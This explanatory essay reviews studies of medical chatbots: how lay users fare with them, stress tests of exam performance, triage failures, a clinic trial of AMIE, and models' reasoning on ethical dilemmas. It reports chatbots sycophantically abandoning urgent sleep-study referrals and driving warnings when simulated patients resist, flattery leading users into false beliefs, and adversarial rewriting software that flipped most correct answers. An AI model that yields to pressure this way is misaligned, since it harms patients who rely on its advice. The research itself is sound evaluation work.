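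Warning people may help too, but probably not enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who updated their beliefs perfectly. Those who knew the chatbot might flatter them fell into false beliefs much less often, but some still did. They could quickly recognise a chatbot that flattered them constantly and learn to discount what it said, so milder flattery may be harder to guard against. The study did not include real people, and real patients do not update their beliefs perfectly.

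### Denying an ability because a machine has it

People can also make the opposite mistake and deny that a program understands just because they know how it works. Weizenbaum observed that once someone explains an impressive program, its "magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and stops calling the program intelligent. This was the right response to ELIZA, because the explanation showed that its rules worked equally well on nonsense. But a full account of how a doctor's neurons produce a diagnosis would not show that she failed to understand the case.

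People may also change their standards for intelligence as machines improve. Turing expected judges to ask about chess and arithmetic. Few do now, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people have come to see social intelligence as the hardest thing for a machine to imitate. This change could be a bias, if people stop counting an ability as intelligence just because a machine has it, or a reasonable correction, since chess programs turned out to play very well without being able to do much else.

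The Finnish judges clearly underrated what a machine could do. In 23 of their assessments they took colloquial language as a sign of a human author, and only two of these were correct, while fifteen were wrong and six undecided. But the judges did not deny an ability that they knew a machine had shown.

The studies of labels come closer, since the same words lose credibility when people learn that a machine wrote them, but they measured how much people valued the words, not whether people thought the author understood anything. A direct test would give doctors the same correct warning about a haemorrhage, attribute it at random to a colleague or a chatbot, and ask whether the author had understood the case. If the doctors said yes more often for the colleague, they could still cite Queloz and Beckmann's argument that a good explanation is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in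 a person. To show bias, the researchers would also have to give the doctors equally good evidence of what each author could do in other cases.

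## Do good scores on medical tests carry over to conversations with patients?

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on some medical licensing exams. An exam question states every fact the answer depends on, in medical terms, and usually lists the possible answers. A patient at home has to decide which facts to mention and what to do with the model's reply.

### An experiment with 1,298 people

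In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do when a chatbot helps them. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios in which someone falls ill, and revised them until all three agreed on the best next step, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering in each scenario.

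The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two scenarios. Participants had to choose the health service they needed and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each consulted one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers.

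When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

The chatbots made no significant difference to whether participants chose the right next step, which matters more to a patient than the name of the disease. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so even people who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would have chosen wrongly in more than four cases out of ten.

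### Where the information went missing

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions. The table shows how often at least one appeared at each stage, and so roughly where people and models left them out.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
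| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the rate fell by 26 percentage points between the first stage and the second, and by at least another 34 between the second and the third. The larger drop therefore came after the models had mentioned a relevant condition.

The first loss occurred partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could come from stress, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

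The models also made mistakes. Two of them began with a correct answer but added wrong ones when the person supplied more details. Another two focused on a minor term in the message, in one case "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and then, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line, though the participants lived in Britain.

The second loss is easier to understand from the numbers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. People's final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they would have done almost as well by picking from the model's suggestions at random. This is not surprising, because someone who can tell which suggested disease fits her symptoms has little need for a chatbot. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, which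 accepted an answer if any condition in it was relevant and therefore put people's shorter lists at a disadvantage.

### Two messages about the same headache

In one scenario, bleeding around the brain gives a 20-year-old student a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Two participants told GPT-4o about the terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

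Some difference in the advice would have been reasonable, but GPT-4o's advice to the person who left out the onset was wrong even on the facts it had. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, so that person needed urgent care anyway.

The participant doesn't deserve much blame. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. On an ability-based account, knowing what to ask is part of understanding a disease, and models may have this ability without using it. When researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku to ask a question about a similar headache, it chose a sensible one, but a patient doesn't know to give a chatbot that instruction.

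One pair of conversations also can't show that the missing detail caused the difference, because GPT-4o's replies vary and it might have given either reply to either message.

The study does not cleanly separate the models' failures from the users'. The models clearly had medical information that people failed to get out of them, so much of the shortfall did not come from a lack of medical knowledge. But a system that understood its task as advising a layperson would ask for missing information and make clear which possibility was urgent. The control group's results also suggest that many people would have chosen badly whatever source they consulted.

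The experiment paid people £2.25 to imagine symptoms they had read about, rather than studying people who were ill. Real patients might do better because they can feel their symptoms, or worse because they are frightened. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, with models that did not write out a chain of thought before answering. A 2026 model may ask better questions and rank its suggestions more clearly, but only repeating the experiment with one would show whether this helps people.

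### Exam scores under stress

Higher exam scores alone would not show that the problem has gone away. Bean and colleagues gave their three models 236 exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios, and the models mostly reached the pass mark of 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the people using that model answered the matching scenario correctly.

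There is also some doubt about what the exam scores measure. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran a series of stress tests on six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used questions that combine a short case with a medical image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. For 175 of these, from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, clinicians agreed that nobody could work out the answer without the image. The researchers then removed the image, reordered the five options, or replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's scores were:

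| | Image removed | Image shown |
|---|---|---|
| Original options | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Options reordered | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| All wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without the image, GPT-5 should have scored about 20%, as it would by guessing. It scored nearly twice that, so the text must have contained clues to the answers. When the wrong options were replaced with irrelevant ones (last row), its score fell to chance. If GPT-5 had simply remembered that a certain disease was the answer, it should still have picked that disease. The drop suggests that it had been using the original wrong options to guess the right one.

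The results look much better for GPT-5 when the images are included. Reordering the options did not lower its score, and irrelevant options made the questions easier, as they would for a doctor. The model evidently used the images. Most exam candidates would also guess if an image were missing. Only GPT-4o often refused to answer, which lowered its score without images to 3.4%, although refusing was arguably the best response.

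In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read, but a drop of more than 30 points suggests that the models often stayed with the answer that usually went with the text. This mistake would be dangerous if a patient sent a photograph of an unusual rash with an ordinary description.

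Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, obtained more dramatic figures with written exam questions. They built software that rewrote each question for up to five rounds, or until the model answered wrongly, for example by adding a distracting story or a physiologically impossible detail. Across 15 models, a median of 94% of initially correct answers became wrong.

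The 94% figure is better evidence that models with high exam scores can have serious weaknesses than of how often patients will encounter them. The software chose its next attack based on each model's replies, whereas patients aren't trying to make the chatbot fail. A review of such tests, *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), warns that they can diverge from clinical reality, for instance because the cases don't resemble routine patient data.

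The models in these tests were also ageing by the time most readers saw the results. Pan and colleagues published in July 2026, but the most robust model they tested was OpenAI's o4-mini, from the previous year. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that, in a newer comparison, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two specialised tools for clinicians on several medical benchmarks. Gu and colleagues found that newer models did better even on altered questions, though only modestly. Particular models' weaknesses may therefore disappear, but there is still reason to be cautious about exam scores.

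### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Researchers soon tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses. According to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

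ChatGPT Health reliably recognised classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, according to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told OPB that the chatbot had trouble with more complicated cases where it had to judge how long a patient could safely wait (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). It overestimated this time in some cases and underestimated it in others. Friends or relatives who played down the symptoms could also influence the recommendation.

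OpenAI replied that the test did not represent how people use ChatGPT. That is partly fair, since people can answer follow-up questions, which a written case doesn't allow. But Bean and colleagues found that involving real users made the results worse, so ChatGPT would not necessarily do better on a more realistic test.

### Patients who would rather not see a doctor

Real patients also argue. Deeban Ratneswaran, who studies how AI fails in the doctor-patient relationship, tested what happens when they do, and he and his colleagues presented the results in September 2026. They wrote seven cases of suspected obstructive sleep apnoea, in which a person's breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Every patient met the guideline criteria for referral to a sleep study. The researchers ran each case in two versions with the same medical facts, according to epocrates' *AI chatbots cave under pressure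 on sleep apnea advice* (2026). The simulated patient cooperated in one version, but played down the symptoms and resisted seeing a specialist in the other.

The researchers held 700 conversations with the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. With cooperative patients, the chatbots recommended a specialist in all 350 conversations. With reluctant patients, they kept to that advice in 225 of 350, or 64%. The best chatbot kept to it in 85.7% of its conversations with reluctant patients, and the worst in 55.7%. If each chatbot had an equal share of the conversations, the other three averaged 60%, so the best chatbot kept to its advice much more often than the rest.

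The chatbots gave in most often in the most dangerous cases. RT, a trade publication for respiratory therapists, reports that they stuck to their advice in only 22% of conversations about a textbook severe case and 32% of conversations with a man who had already dozed off while driving.

The perfect score with cooperative patients shows that the chatbots had the relevant medical knowledge, so the failure looks like sycophancy. A doctor who gives in to a stubborn patient may also understand the disease. But sycophancy doesn't fully excuse the chatbots in the driving case, because an adviser can accept a patient's right to refuse a referral and still warn him not to drive. When the chatbots dropped the referral, they usually left out the driving risk as well.

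epocrates also reports that the chatbots never overestimated the risk. This is less informative than it sounds, because every patient in the study needed a referral. To look for the opposite mistake, researchers would need patients who demand care they don't need. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) describes a test closer to this, in which simulated emergency patients press for a particular intervention over ten exchanges, for example by citing a study they claim to have read.

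Patients sometimes have good reasons for pushing back, and an adviser has to be able to tell these from bad ones. *MedPRESS* (2026) includes a patient with possible warning signs of a stroke who feels mostly normal again and wants to wait for a routine appointment. She says that the same thing happened before and turned out fine, that her family wouldn't rush to hospital, and that articles she has read recommend staying at home. With many illnesses, an earlier harmless episode would be a reason to worry less, but it is a poor reason here because a brief blockage of blood to the brain typically clears by itself and can still precede a full stroke. Her family's opinion is not medical evidence. A chatbot that understood this could take her experience seriously and still tell her to go to hospital.

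Chatbots that patients already use show a similar weakness. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested three triage chatbots, which help people decide how urgently they need care, with simulated users modelled on each chatbot's real users. The underlying models tended to soften urgent advice when the simulated users objected. The developers could then add safeguards.

Others are trying to correct this weakness through training. *ResidencyRL* (2026) describes practice conversations in which Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the patient. Some of these patients have an emergency but blame harmless causes and resist calling an ambulance. Before each reply, the simulator checks its draft for eleven kinds of fault, including being too cooperative.

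That check matters because simulated patients can behave differently from real ones. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants, the simulated people named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people had. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated people chose the right next step or none did. Real people varied much more, and the simulated scores predicted theirs poorly or not at all. The sleep apnoea study is therefore good evidence that resistance can change a chatbot's advice, but its 64% is not an estimate of how often real patients get the right advice.

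### A chatbot in a Boston clinic

The best evidence for medical chatbots comes from systems designed to interview patients. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) had matched or outperformed primary care doctors in conversations with actors playing patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested it with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025.

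AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model with no extra medical training. Its distinguishing feature was the way its instructions organised the conversation. Throughout, it updated a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and used these to choose its next question. Before giving an assessment, it summarised the case and invited the patient to correct the summary. These steps address the first of the two losses in Bean and colleagues' experiment, because the patient no longer has to guess which symptoms to mention.

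One hundred patients talked to AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment, and 98 of them then saw a clinician, who received the transcript. Eight weeks later, three doctors determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's first suggestion was right, or very close, for 56% of patients. The diagnosis was among its first three suggestions for 75% and its first seven for 90%. Doctors rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans without knowing who had written them, and found no significant difference in overall quality. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money.

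The comparison with the clinicians is weaker because they could read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnosis. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and for many of them it was the clinician's own conclusion. If AMIE had influenced that conclusion, the study would have counted the resulting agreement as accuracy. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these patients, but illnesses that need no test may also be easier to recognise. Its accuracy remained high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

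A doctor watched every conversation over a video link, ready to stop it if the patient seemed at risk of harm. None of the doctors had to. This is encouraging, but 100 conversations can't rule out uncommon dangers. If 3% of such conversations needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 would still be:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The patients were also at lower risk than the general public. Clinic staff had already excluded emergencies, and the researchers excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health problems. Neither the woman with the sudden headache nor the pregnant woman with pre-eclampsia could have taken part.

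*The Lancet* published the study in October 2026. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that a doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious. Clinicians read the transcript and filled in a questionnaire for 44 cases, and said AMIE had helped them prepare in 75% of them. The researchers concluded that the evidence does not yet support using such a system on its own. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, said the study can't show how safe AMIE would be without a supervising doctor, because every patient also spoke to one after the chat.

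Google has since extended this work to simulated video consultations, which Palepu (2026) describes in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*. Another Google system, a personal health agent, did better than Gemini on health tasks, but Diaz (2026), in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, reports safety gaps in 17% of its summaries.

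The AMIE study and the experiment by Bean and colleagues measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other. The Boston researchers counted how often AMIE named the right disease, while the low figures in the British experiment were for what people concluded after the conversation. The closest British equivalent to AMIE's 90% is the 66% to 73% of conversations in which a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition. The cases and models differed too much for a direct comparison, but AMIE's higher figure makes it plausible that a newer model instructed to interview patients can get much of the information they would otherwise leave out.

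The Boston study did not test whether patients can act on the answer, because the patients all had an appointment within days and a clinician decided what to do next. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign real patients who had not yet decided whether to seek care to either a current chatbot or their usual sources of advice, and record where they went and what happened to them.

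## Can a chatbot give sound advice on an ethical dilemma in medicine?

Doctors and ethicists often analyse a dilemma using four principles, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress popularised in 1979. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PRINCIPLISMQA*, describe them roughly as follows:

- Autonomy means respecting a patient's right to make informed decisions about her care, including the decision to refuse treatment.
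- Beneficence means acting in the patient's best interest.
- Non-maleficence means avoiding unnecessary harm or suffering.
- Justice means distributing care fairly and treating patients equally.

The principles often conflict, and the framework deliberately does not rank them, so identifying which principles conflict does not settle what to do. For example, if a competent patient refuses a treatment that would save her life, autonomy favours respecting the refusal and beneficence favours the treatment.

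### What an ethicist adds

Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, describe a case from one author's work as a clinical ethicist. A 17-year-old boy had been HIV positive since birth and had taken antiretroviral drugs all his life. During a hospital stay for something minor, the medical routines became too much for him and he began refusing the drugs. He clearly understood his situation. The danger to his health distressed the nurses, but so did the thought of forcing the drugs on him.

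The ethicist agreed with the nurses that it can be right to force a life-saving drug on a distressed patient, especially if one dose is enough. But this boy would have needed the drugs twice a day, indefinitely, and they could only help him in the long run if he cooperated. Forcing him would have repeatedly violated his autonomy for little benefit. Once the nurses saw how his case differed from an emergency that needs a single dose, they could explain the decision to his family and their colleagues.

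Ethicists also turn the staff's unease into a specific question, explain the moral drawbacks of each option, and answer new questions as the case develops. A chatbot that lists the four principles does very little of this.

### Questions with agreed answers

Chatbots do very well when experts agree on the answer. *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* (Sokol, 2026) used 11 scenarios about professional boundaries, such as relationships with patients. Four professors of medical ethics had determined the correct answers. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22 out of 22, and DeepSeek scored 21.

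Sokol had removed a scenario in which a clinician has mentioned a celebrity patient to a relative, because the professors disagreed about it. All four thought the best course was to disclose nothing more, but they chose three different answers as the worst. Leaving the scenario out made the test fairer to mark, but it also means that the perfect scores show knowledge of professional rules more than judgement in a real dilemma. That knowledge is still useful, and Sokol recommends ChatGPT to clinicians as one source of help alongside colleagues and ethics committees.

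Hong and colleagues tested harder cases, taken from the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. They turned the journal's expert commentaries into lists of key points, and a language model scored each answer by how many points it covered. They also tested ethical knowledge with multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 74.4% on knowledge and 80.7% on the cases, while Gemma3-27B, a smaller model, scored 65.5% and 40.1%. A model can know the principles and still apply them poorly, though the strongest model in this 2025 test did not have that problem. The commentaries were public online, so the models may have learned from some of them.

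### When the dilemma has gone

Some models have given the usual answer to a famous dilemma even after researchers removed the conflict from it. Shelly Soffer, Vera Sorin, Girish Nadkarni and Eyal Klang reported this in *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (July 2025).

In one well-known dilemma, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that their child needs to survive. The parents' authority conflicts with the child's interests, and the usual advice is to override the refusal. The researchers changed the case so that the parents had already consented, and the right advice was simply to give the transfusion. But according to Mount Sinai, the New York health system where Nadkarni and Klang work, many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal. A doctor who followed this advice might seek an unnecessary court order.

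The researchers also altered a riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy because he is her son. They stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother. Newer models made the same kind of mistake on riddles with the trick removed when they had to answer without reasoning first.

The transfusion error is serious because the parents' consent is the most important fact in the altered case. But the error shows only that a model sometimes overlooks such a fact when a case is famous, and most dilemmas on a hospital ward are not. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and a current reasoning model might well notice the consent.

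A related test used newer models and less familiar cases. In *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) rewrote the morally important sentences in 50 dilemmas and gave them to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When only the wording changed, fewer than 9% of answers differed from the model's usual choice, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. When the rewriting reversed the meaning, for instance by making the patient prefer the other treatment, 23% of answers differed.

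So the models responded to the moral content, but in about three quarters of trials they kept their original recommendation. Some of those answers may have been right, because every case involved at least two principles and a reversed preference doesn't necessarily outweigh everything else. Without judging when each answer *should* have changed, we can't tell from the 23% how often the models overlooked something important.

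### Working out what a model values

Chandak and colleagues developed a method called VALUEPRISM, mainly to find out which principles a model favours when it has to choose. GPT-5.2 drafted the dilemmas, each with two possible recommendations, and physicians edited or rejected the drafts. Twelve models then answered each of the final 50 cases ten times in January 2026. Twenty-five US physicians answered each case once.

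In one case, a doctor must decide whether to hold a patient in a psychiatric emergency against the patient's will. According to the researchers' labels, holding the patient promotes beneficence and non-maleficence but violates autonomy and justice. They gave each option +1 for a principle it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second option's score from the first gives a difference, Δ, for each principle. If p is the probability of choosing the first option, the formula is:

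log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

A, B, N and J stand for the four principles. Each weight w measures how strongly a principle influences the choices of a particular model or physician. The researchers estimated the weights from all 50 cases, then converted them into shares that add up to 100% by calculating exp(w / 0.262) for each principle and dividing by the sum of the four results.

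Suppose that not holding the patient has the opposite effect on every principle. The differences are then −2 for autonomy and justice and +2 for beneficence and non-maleficence. Because they add up to zero, the published shares are enough to work out what the formula predicts:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 2 × 0.262 × log((B × N) / (A × J))

For GPT-5.2, the fraction is (0.676 × 0.121) / (0.061 × 0.142) ≈ 9.4. The right-hand side is then about 1.18, which gives a 76% chance of recommending the hold. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the physicians and three other models.

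| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Justice | Predicted chance of hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% | 78% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 76% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same predicted chance for different reasons. GPT-5.2's choices mostly favoured benefiting the patient, while Claude's favoured avoiding harm. In a case where these two aims conflicted, their choices would tend to differ.

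Models usually gave the same answer nearly every time they faced the same case, so the moderate figure of 76% for GPT-5.2 suggests that the four principles explain only part of the models' choices. Other details of a case, or considerations that don't fit the four labels, must explain the rest. The figure does not mean that GPT-5.2 would recommend the hold in 76 of 100 identical conversations.

### How close the models came to the physicians

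Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the same distance of the physicians' pooled profile as 95% of individual physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a share of only 6% to 13%.

The eight models may have fallen within the physicians' range partly because each physician answered each case only once. The physicians' individual profiles are therefore rough estimates that vary partly by chance, which makes the range easier to fall within. When Chandak and colleagues used a statistical method that allowed for this, four more models, including Claude Opus 4.5, probably fell outside the range. Gemini 3 Pro stayed close to the physicians under both methods.

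The labels are also open to dispute. When physicians relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels, any two of them agreed 59% of the time. With the new labels, only two of the 12 models kept the same full order of priorities. The ranking of the models by how far they differed from the physicians changed much less, so the study is better evidence that GPT-5.2 differed from this group of physicians than of exactly how much it valued justice.

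Evidence about outcomes can also show that a label is wrong. *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* describes evidence that involuntary admission leaves patients worse off in cases where some physicians would admit them and others would not. If that applies to the patient in the example, the hold no longer promotes beneficence or non-maleficence, and there may be little to weigh against autonomy. An ethical adviser therefore has to know what a hold does to patients as well as which values matter.

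### Does consistency show judgement?

In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians' votes. But a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in about 80% of cases, and its answers varied no more on the cases that divided the physicians than on the others. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose an option, about 99% of replies still recommended one of the two.

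They describe this as a failure to reflect the range of reasonable opinion, but they compared repeated answers from one model with single answers from 25 people. One physician might also give the same answer ten times, and few patients would want a doctor who chose at random whether to recommend a psychiatric hold, with odds that matched how her colleagues were divided. Consistency on a divisive case is therefore not evidence that a model lacks judgement.

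Inconsistency can be such a sign. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) tested an older model, Llama 2, on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost all of its apparent preferences. Those preferences cannot reasonably be called moral judgements. The newer models in the VALUEPRISM study passed a much harder rewording test.

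However, consistency is not enough for judgement. A model that always recommended overriding the parents would be consistent, and wrong whenever they had consented. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity outside medicine. Three models never engaged in insider trading in 27,000 trials of a published scenario, even when the researchers reworded it. The models may have had a stable disposition against insider trading, or they may have learned in training to recognise that scenario.

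A good adviser could give the same recommendation every time and still tell the patient that other doctors would disagree. The models partly do this. In the VALUEPRISM cases, their explanations mentioned on average 86% of the relevant principles, counting both sides equally, though they gave more space to some than to others. In dilemmas from everyday life, *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) found that up to 72% of a model's chains of thought expressed no uncertainty before choosing, and up to 31% considered at most one person with a stake in the outcome. Instructing the models to list the people affected and state what they did not know reduced the first figure to between 1% and 24% and the second to under 1%. So at least some of the problem comes from how people instruct the models.

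### When models agree with each other

A hospital might put the same dilemma to several models and trust the answer they agree on. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of agreement by giving five models 60 short dilemmas with yes-or-no questions, three times each. Individual models gave the same answer every time in 85% to 100% of cases. Pairs of models agreed in 79% of comparisons, but the five models split on 27 of the 59 cases that all of them answered.

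Much of the disagreement came from Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, whose answer was the only one that differed in 13 cases. The published splits imply that the other four models' answers matched each other in about 86% to 88% of comparisons. Llama-3-8B answered yes to only 17% of the proposed actions, while the others answered yes to between 39% and 44%.

The models sometimes gave the same answer for different reasons. Two investigators compared the explanations for seven dilemmas in which all five models had said no, and found materially different justifications in two of the seven. This matters because a new fact about a patient may undermine one justification but not another. The dilemmas had a median length of 18 words, so they left out most of what an ethicist would ask about. Nobody on the research team was a trained ethicist.

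Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues (2024), in *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, found that three models agreed with each other 76.8% of the time, while 12 physicians did so 55.9% of the time. They suggested that the models' consistency could make them useful consultants. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the models' opinions are not independent. The models learned from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes. The models had also written the questions.

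### One model's priorities for everyone

Suppose 1,000 patients are in the same situation as the psychiatric patient and each sees a different physician. If 46% of the physicians choose the hold, as the formula predicts, 460 patients will be held. If all 1,000 physicians instead follow one model that always gives the same answer, either every patient will be held or none will.

The consistency of a model's advice has some merit, because whether a hospital detains someone shouldn't depend on who is on duty, and treating similar patients alike is part of justice. But patients who seem similar in the description given to the model may care about different things. A patient who disagrees with one doctor can often find another with different priorities, whereas if every doctor uses the same model, the second opinion may be the same as the first.

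Chandak and colleagues call this risk a deployment monoculture. It could arise even though different companies' models have different priorities. As a group, the 12 models varied about as much as the physicians did, but a patient usually gets advice from only one model. Consulting several models would help only if someone decided which to include and how to resolve their disagreements, and these are ethical decisions too.

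A software update can also change the model's priorities. In July 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol. Autonomy's share had risen from 6.1% to 12.0%, and the model's usual recommendation was different in six of the 50 cases. The new priorities were slightly closer to the physicians' and just within the range for individual physicians. That is probably an improvement, but a hospital that installed the update would have changed its advice in those six cases without anyone there deciding to.

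### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

The principle of autonomy is hardest to apply when a patient can no longer speak. Relatives must then give a substituted judgement, the decision the patient would have made, and they often get it wrong. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed studies that mostly used hypothetical treatments and found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' preferences 68% of the time.

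Annette Rid and Wendler later proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various conditions, and record facts such as their age, sex and religion. A statistical model would then estimate the probability that an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would want a treatment.

Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more personal version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). It would adapt a language model to an individual patient, using material such as her emails, medical records and earlier treatment decisions. They argued that this was technically feasible, but did not test it in a clinical trial.

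Beating relatives' 68% accuracy would not be enough to justify using a predictor, because researchers would also need to know which patients it gets wrong. Suppose 80% of people like the patient would refuse a ventilator (an invented figure). A predictor that always answered "refuse" would be right 80% of the time, but wrong about every patient who wanted to live on a ventilator. Relatives who were right only 68% of the time might recognise some of those patients.

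Predictions are also hard to check for the patients who need them. Researchers can compare predictions with what healthy people say they would want, but people sometimes change their minds when they become ill.

Even if a model could predict a patient's choice perfectly, one could object that predicting her choice is different from making it on her behalf. A pollster who could predict a citizen's vote with certainty would still have no right to cast it for her. Someone who decides for a patient has to consider what her reasons would have been and take responsibility for acting on them. Her reasons play no part in a prediction based on the choices of similar people. If she had left a letter refusing a ventilator, a statistical model might count it as one more piece of data that raised the probability of refusal from 80% to 90%, while her family might reasonably think it settled the matter.

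The best reply is that the patient can't decide in any case and a relative's decision isn't hers either, so the choice is between different ways of guessing what she would want. If respecting her means doing what she would have wanted, ignoring good evidence about her wishes seems disrespectful. Part of the objection also doesn't apply to the personal version, because it works from her own writing, which may include her reasons.

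This reply supports giving the prediction to the people who decide, but not replacing their judgment with it. A daughter who reads that her mother would probably have refused can compare this with what she remembers, and may know that her mother wrote the relevant emails during a depression. The case for relying on the prediction alone would be stronger if the patient had agreed to that in advance, since following it would then carry out her own decision.

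### Why an adviser must be able to give reasons

Byrnes and Robinson argue that AI programs can't do an ethicist's work because they can't explain why one moral consideration outweighs another. They mean programs that learn from cases labelled "permissible" or "problematic" and then classify new ones. Such a program might recommend that the nurses respect the boy's refusal and show that it gave autonomy a higher weight than beneficence. Byrnes and Robinson compare this explanation to saying that a football team won because it scored more points.

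The same criticism applies to the VALUEPRISM profiles. If GPT-5.2 recommends holding a psychiatric patient, beneficence's 67.6% share in its choices explains very little, because the patient will want to know why her well-being justifies locking her up.

Byrnes and Robinson also present a dilemma about authority. If clinicians are free to ignore a program's advice, they will follow it only when they already agree, so there is little point in asking for it. If they must follow it, nothing protects the patient when the program is wrong.

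An ethicist's advice can avoid this dilemma because she gives reasons, which can change people's minds without being binding. The nurses learned that forcing a single dose on someone is different from forcing a drug on them twice a day for years, and they could see for themselves why that mattered. They didn't have to obey her, and they didn't simply look for someone who agreed with them.

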